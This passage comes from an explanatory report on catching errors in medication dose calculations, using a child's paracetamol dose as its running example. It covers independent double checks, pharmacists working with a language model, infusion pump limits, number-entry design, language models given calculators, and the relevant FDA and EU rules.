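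#### Why sharing a calculation spoils the check

Suppose that one person misses 30% of errors. If a second person is equally good and works separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss an error only

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of the time. Now suppose that the second person sees the first one's figures. They are likely to start from the same assumption and read the label expecting to find what the first person found. If they miss 80% of the errors that the first person missed, the pair will miss

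0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

The second check then catches only a fifth of the errors that the first check missed, instead of more than two thirds. The first person may also take less care because someone else will check. If that raises their miss rate from 30% to 40%, the pair will miss 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of errors, more than the 30% that one careful person would miss alone.

These numbers are invented, but both problems are real. In a randomised simulation published in 2026, 82 nurses at two children's hospitals gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs that checked independently. Pairs found 78% of the errors, and nurses checking alone found 66%. The benefit was limited to nurses with at least five years' experience, who found 63% alone and 83% in pairs. Less experienced nurses found 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. But they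 found clearly more errors alone than as the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the second nurse.

So an independent second check can work, though it took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines.

The parent might ask their partner, "Is 300 divided by 120, times 5, really 12.5?" The partner would do the sum and say yes, having checked only the part that was right. If the parent instead handed over the bottle and asked how many millilitres contain 300 mg, the partner would have to read the strength and would get 6 mL. Asking what dose the child needs would also test the 300 mg. A pharmacist can do this in about a minute if the parent brings or reads out the label and doesn't begin with "I'm giving 12.5 mL, is that all right?"

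### Having a language model check

A language model can serve as the second checker when no other person is available. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this with six pharmacists in Singapore in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*. The researchers wrote 40 complex patient cases containing 91 prescribing problems, such as wrong doses and harmful drug combinations. The pharmacists reviewed cases alone and with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

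| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All problems found | 46% | 61% |
| Problems with the dosing regimen found | 52% | 43% |

When they used the model, pharmacists found more problems of every kind except wrong dosing regimens (amount, frequency or duration), where they did worse. The study had only six pharmacists, so both the overall improvement and the decline on dosing could be due to chance. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a checker that helps overall also helps with numbers.

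Ong and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the most current dosing guidelines because its training was general. The pharmacists may also have trusted the model when it flagged nothing, as the medical students trusted the absence of an alert. Newer models are much better at dosing calculations, so the 43% probably understates what pharmacists could achieve with one now. But pharmacists could also be more likely to trust a better model when it flags nothing.

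In the workflow that Ong and colleagues propose, the model reviews the prescription first and writes a note for the pharmacist to read. This saves time but makes the pharmacist's review less independent, much as a nurse's check is less independent when another nurse has said what to expect. If pharmacists reviewed the order first and then compared their findings with the model's, the two checks would be separate, but pharmacists would have to do a full review each time.

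A second assistant is a useful check on the paracetamol dose only if it is given the fact the first one lacked, the strength of the liquid. If the parent just asks whether 12.5 mL is right for a 20 kg child, it may also assume the weaker liquid and confirm the figure. If the parent instead provides the child's weight and a photograph of the label and asks for the volume, without mentioning 12.5 mL, it can calculate the correct dose of 6 mL.

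## Limits and calculations built into the system

A parent who sees nothing wrong with a dose of 12.5 mL won't photograph the label or ask a second assistant. Some safeguards work even when the user doesn't suspect an error. Software can block an extreme dose, reject a malformed number, or refuse to calculate until someone enters the strength of the medicine. Hospitals have long used dose limits on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate.

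### How an infusion pump checks a dose

Older infusion pumps accepted almost any rate in millilitres per hour. A "smart" pump holds a drug library, in which the hospital sets limits for each drug and often for each ward. The nurse selects the drug and enters the dose, and the software compares the dose with the limits. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains that the nurse can confirm a soft-limit warning and continue, but can't override a hard limit.

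Suppose that a drug has a soft limit of 10 mL an hour and a hard limit of 20, and that the doctor has ordered 4. (These numbers are invented.)

| The nurse enters | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| 40 mL an hour | Blocks the infusion |
| 14 mL an hour | Warns, then starts if the nurse confirms |
| 8 mL an hour | Starts without a warning |

The last rate is double the order. A soft limit of 7 would catch it, but would also warn about every patient who needs 8. A hard limit has to be at least as high as the largest dose any patient properly needs. If proper doses of a drug range from 2 to 20 units an hour, a patient who needs 2 can get ten times the proper dose without crossing the limit. Limits per kilogram of body weight narrow the range, which matters most on wards where patients differ greatly in size.

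A hospital can find out in advance which errors the limits on its infusion pumps would miss. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, where 21 of 601 reported medication errors involved a wrong infusion rate. The study then used 226 test cases on pumps programmed for two imaginary babies, of 1 kg and 3.5 kg. The cases included rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and rates meant for a different drug.

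### Errors that pumps stop and errors that get past them

The review *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a two-year study in adult intensive care in which smart pumps prevented 1,136 errors, 74 of them among the most severe. The ECLIPSE protocol summarises a hospital-wide survey by Husch and colleagues with a much less encouraging result. They examined infusions on ordinary pumps, found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs, and estimated that smart pumps not connected to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these 51 errors.

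Both results can be true. The first counts the errors that pumps stopped, but not those that got through. The second starts from all the errors that observers found, and a rate can differ from the ordered rate without being extreme. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* reports that recent studies judged at most 1.1% of the errors and discrepancies they observed to be potentially harmful. Preventing one error in 51 could therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on which error it was.

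An unconnected pump has no record of the prescription, so it can compare a rate with what is normal for the drug but not with what the doctor ordered for this patient. It will accept a normal dose meant for another patient, and it may accept a drug that the nurse selected by mistake if the rate is within that drug's limits. Connecting the pump to the prescribing system allows a comparison with the order, but a wrong order would still pass, as one did when a nurse scanned Pablo Garcia's tablets.

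Limits also protect only the infusions that nurses program through the library. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* describes a neonatal unit where nurses used a basic mode without these checks for 11–16% of infusions, even though they used the library more than nurses in earlier studies had. The staff said the library lacked many of the fluids they gave. Adding those fluids would probably help more than reminding nurses to use the library. Even when nurses use the library, they can dismiss the alerts that soft limits trigger.

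### Designing the way people enter numbers

*Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a patient who died after a nurse programmed a pump for 68 mL an hour instead of 6.8. The decimal point key needed more force than the digit keys, and the pump gave no sign when it failed to register a press.

They also typed a malformed number, 1.2.3, into a range of devices and programs. One infusion pump read it as 1.3 and another as 1.2. A calculator for kidney function read it as 123, and Microsoft Excel treated it as text, which can count as zero in a sum.

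Thimbleby and Cairns propose an entry screen that beeps, turns red and will not continue when a number breaks the standard format for doses. It rejects a second decimal point, a decimal point with no digit before it (.5) and a needless zero after the decimal point (1.0). This rule would have blocked the entry ".2", which the Omnipod 5 app turned into 2 units of insulin.

To estimate the benefit of blocking malformed numbers, the researchers simulated people hitting wrong keys while entering every number from 0.01 to 99.99. Blocking prevented between 33% and 55% of the errors that changed a number at least tenfold, depending mainly on how often a wrong key ended the entry early. When the researchers say that blocking roughly halves such errors, they are assuming that wrong keys end entries early fairly often.

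The simulation involved no users, so it couldn't show how people respond to being blocked. Thimbleby and Cairns suggest that some might add digits until the device accepts the number, or take less care because they feel protected. The rule also can't catch 68 in place of 6.8 if the decimal point never registers. Because 68 is a well-formed number, only a dose limit could stop that error automatically.

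#### Keypads and step buttons

A device can rule out malformed numbers by having people raise or lower a displayed value. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared this design with a keypad. Each participant entered the same 100 numbers between 0 and 10 with both designs while a camera tracked their eyes. The table covers the 19 people whose eye movements the researchers could record.

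| | Keypad | Step buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per number | 1.7 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Errors left uncorrected, per person | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Average gap between the number entered and the right one, when wrong | 70.9 | 0.9 |
| Missing decimal points | 28 | 0 |
| Time spent looking at the display, per person | 26 seconds | 553 seconds |

People using the keypad mostly watched the keys, so they often missed what appeared on the display, while people using step buttons had to watch the number change. The difference in the number of errors is less certain than the difference in their size. Near the end of the experiment, the software repeated some key presses to imitate a faulty keypad. If that part is excluded, along with one participant who made far more errors than anyone else, the difference in the number of errors could be due to chance.

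In *A Performance Review of Number Entry Interfaces* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2013), 33 people entered 20 numbers with each of five designs on a model of a medical device.

| Design | Average time per number | Uncorrected errors | Errors of more than double or half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad | 4.1 seconds | 4 | 4 |
| Up and down buttons for each digit | 6.8 seconds | 16 | 3 |
| Cursor to select a digit, with up and down buttons | 8.0 seconds | 0 | 0 |
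| Dial | 10.7 seconds | 21 | 5 |
| Step buttons for the whole number | 16.4 seconds | 11 | 1 |

Keypad errors were rare but large, and one was off by more than a factor of ten. The cursor design had no uncorrected errors in 660 entries, but its advantage was statistically reliable only against the dial. More than half of the unnoticed errors involved an extra zero, such as 4.05 for 4.5. The researchers suspect that some people confuse tenths with hundredths, a problem that changing the button layout will not fix.

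Units need the same care as digits. On one pump that Thimbleby and Cairns examined, the old digits stayed on the screen when the user changed units. Someone who typed 99 in micrograms an hour, switched to millilitres and typed 1 could end up with 991 mL an hour. An input box that accepts only kilograms removes the option to switch units. But a fixed unit helps only people who notice it, as the Septra overdose in San Francisco showed.

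People usually type numbers to an assistant inside a sentence, so they can make the same large errors as on a keypad, but without fixed boxes for entering the values. An assistant could reduce the risk by showing the values it has read, with their units, before it calculates.

### Giving a language model a calculator

Tested formulas can prevent errors that an entry screen cannot. Goodell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, first gave ChatGPT 48 medical calculation tasks and found a third of its answers wrong. In 10,000 further trials, they gave models either reference text, a general tool for running code, or calculators built for specific medical tasks. The calculators helped most, cutting wrong answers from 88% to 16% for models based on LLaMA, an openly available model family, and from 64% to 4.8% for models based on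 GPT.

Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, separated the effect of running code from the effect of using a tested formula. They tested two small open models on the corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. In one comparison, both models received the correct formula and patient values, then either did the calculation themselves or wrote a short program to do it. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* used the same benchmark, but had GPT-5.5 write 55 reusable calculators and a smaller model extract the values from the patient's note.

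| Study | Model | Wrong or missing answers without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodell and colleagues | Based on LLaMA | 88% | 16% |
| Goodell and colleagues | Based on GPT | 64% | 4.8% |
| Ocampo Osorio and colleagues | Qwen2.5, smaller | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| Ocampo Osorio and colleagues | Qwen2.5, larger | 16.5% | 9.5% |
| *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 30.5% | 13.3% |

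The studies set different tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. For the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the improvement could be chance.

Running code helped little without the right formula and values. When the two Qwen2.5 models had to recall the formula and find the values themselves, their programs gave the right answer only 28% and 45% of the time. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also tried 22 calculators written by hand, which covered 440 of the 1,100 questions. The calculators answered all 440 correctly when given the right values, and about 97% correctly when a model took the values from the note. They returned no answer to the other 660 questions. A test that counts only right answers gives no credit for this, though a missing dose is usually safer than a wrong one. The researchers recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, letting the model write a program where none does, and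 giving no answer where neither is trustworthy.

The model-written programs often failed because they converted units that were already correct or used the neighbouring row of a scoring table. Verified calculators avoid these errors but can still apply an outdated formula. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had concerns about the version, use or coefficients of 16 of the benchmark's 55 formulas, and current guidelines had replaced four of them. A calculator therefore needs to be tested and to give the source and date of its formula.

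#### What goes wrong with the tool in place

Even with the calculators that GPT-5.5 wrote, 146 answers were wrong. In 80 of these cases, the smaller model had taken a wrong value from the note, and in the other 66 the error was in the calculator. One of those 66 questions asked for the dose of dexamethasone equivalent to a patient's 162.9 mg of hydrocortisone. Both drugs are steroids. The program searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found it inside the longer word, and used the conversion for the wrong drug. It returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about 19% too little. GPT-5.5 had checked each calculator against only eight examples.

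The reading step is hard because one wrong value can spoil an answer. The smaller model got 97.5% of values right, but these calculators need an average of six. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be

0.975⁶ ≈ 0.86

Someone or something also has to choose the calculator. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which the best model, OpenAI's o1, picked the right one for 66% of 100 questions, compared with an average of 79.5% for two people. Newer models probably do better, but having more calculators also means more wrong choices. *AgentMD* describes a system that built more than 2,000 calculators from published research. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their tests, which is impressive for automatic work but too low for calculating a dose that nobody will check.

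A correct final number is weak evidence that the steps were sound. *From Scores to Steps* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on medical calculations fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when the researchers scored each step as well as the answer. A developer who tests only final answers could approve a system that gets some of them right by luck.

### The same checks for a dose of paracetamol

An assistant could combine these measures for the parent with the stronger bottle. It would require the child's weight and the strength on the label, and then pass both to a tested program:

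volume = weight × dose per kilogram ÷ strength

20 kg × 15 mg/kg ÷ 50 mg/mL = 6 mL

If either value were missing, the assistant would ask for it instead of giving a figure. Developers can't take this safeguard for granted. Of the 46 insulin apps that Huckvale and colleagues tested, 11 flagged extreme values, but only one stopped the calculation.

A unit check carries the units through the calculation. In the example, kilograms cancel, then milligrams cancel, and millilitres remain. If the program multiplied by the strength instead of dividing, the result would be in milligrams squared per millilitre, which isn't a unit of volume. A range check then compares the dose with a drug reference, but neither check catches every mistake.

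| Mistake | Which check could stop it |
|---|---|
| The parent doesn't mention the strength | The required field |
| The program multiplies by the strength | The unit check |
| A slip turns 6 mL into 60 mL | The range check |
| The parent enters 44 pounds as 44 kg | A comparison of the weight with the child's age |
| The child had a dose an hour ago | Only a required field for earlier doses |
| The parent enters the weight of the child's older brother | Probably none |

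The least obvious case is a weight in pounds treated as kilograms. For a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kg), the program would calculate 44 × 15 = 660 mg, which is 33 mg per kilogram instead of 15. A limit in milligrams per kilogram would not catch this error, because the check would divide by the same wrong weight and get 15 again. A check therefore needs at least one fact that the calculation didn't use.

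Similarly, a check on the millilitres alone would have passed the original 12.5 mL, so the required field does most of the work here.

### What products do and what the law requires

Spreadsheets already separate calculation from text. If an assistant writes a sum as a formula, anyone can inspect it, and it gives the same result each time. In 2025, Microsoft introduced a COPILOT function for Excel that puts a language model's reply in a cell. The documentation told users to choose ordinary formulas for tasks that need accuracy or reproducibility, but this only helps if users follow the advice. Formulas can also go wrong without warning. Thimbleby and Cairns showed that when someone had typed "3.1." in a column, with a stray full stop, Excel left that cell out of the total.

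The rules for health software depend heavily on whether the law treats it as a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from being treated as one. To qualify, the software must serve health professionals and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Software that recommends a dose to a patient or a parent doesn't qualify.

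A general-purpose assistant may fall outside medical device regulation, because a product's status depends on what its maker intends it for. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people can still ask it for a drug dose.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the article calls "automation bias". The overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output. An amendment postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. Article 14 does not cover a general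 assistant that works out a household budget or how much paint a bedroom needs.

Both sets of rules rely heavily on a person to review the output. This is a weak safeguard because reviewers often accept wrong numbers. Article 14 does not itself require a range check or a refusal when an input is missing, though other device rules may lead a manufacturer to add them.

### The costs of built-in checks

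A hard limit will sometimes block a dose that a patient needs. If this happens often, staff will look for a way around it, which may have no protection. Suppose that a pump's limits stop 60% of serious errors and that nurses bypass the library for 11% of infusions. The hospital then tightens the limits so that they stop 70% of errors, but bypassing rises to 30%.

0.89 × 60% ≈ 53% of serious errors stopped before

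0.70 × 70% = 49% stopped after

The stricter limits would protect fewer patients. All the figures except the 11% are invented, but they show why a hospital should track bypassing whenever it changes a limit.

Users can bypass an assistant's checks even more easily. A parent who doesn't know a child's weight may guess, and one who is refused may switch to an assistant that asks no questions. The assistant should therefore require few fields and, when it refuses, tell the person where to find the missing fact. The extra effort is easy to justify for medicines. In the experiment with five designs, entering each number took four seconds longer with the cursor than with the keypad, which is acceptable for a dose but annoying for a shopping list.

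People may also check less once they know that a system checks itself. Suppose that users catch half of all errors on their own. A developer then adds checks that stop 90% of the errors they cover and none of the others, and users stop checking altogether. If *s* is the share of errors that the new checks cover, the share that gets through is

0.1 × *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 − 0.9 × *s*

This is lower than the original 50% only if *s* is above about 56%. Below that, more errors would get through with the safeguards than without them. The assumption that users stop checking completely is extreme, and the experiments above didn't measure how far checking falls. But the covered share may shrink as assistants improve, because more of the remaining errors will be plausible values for the wrong patient, product or year, the kind range checks are least able to catch.
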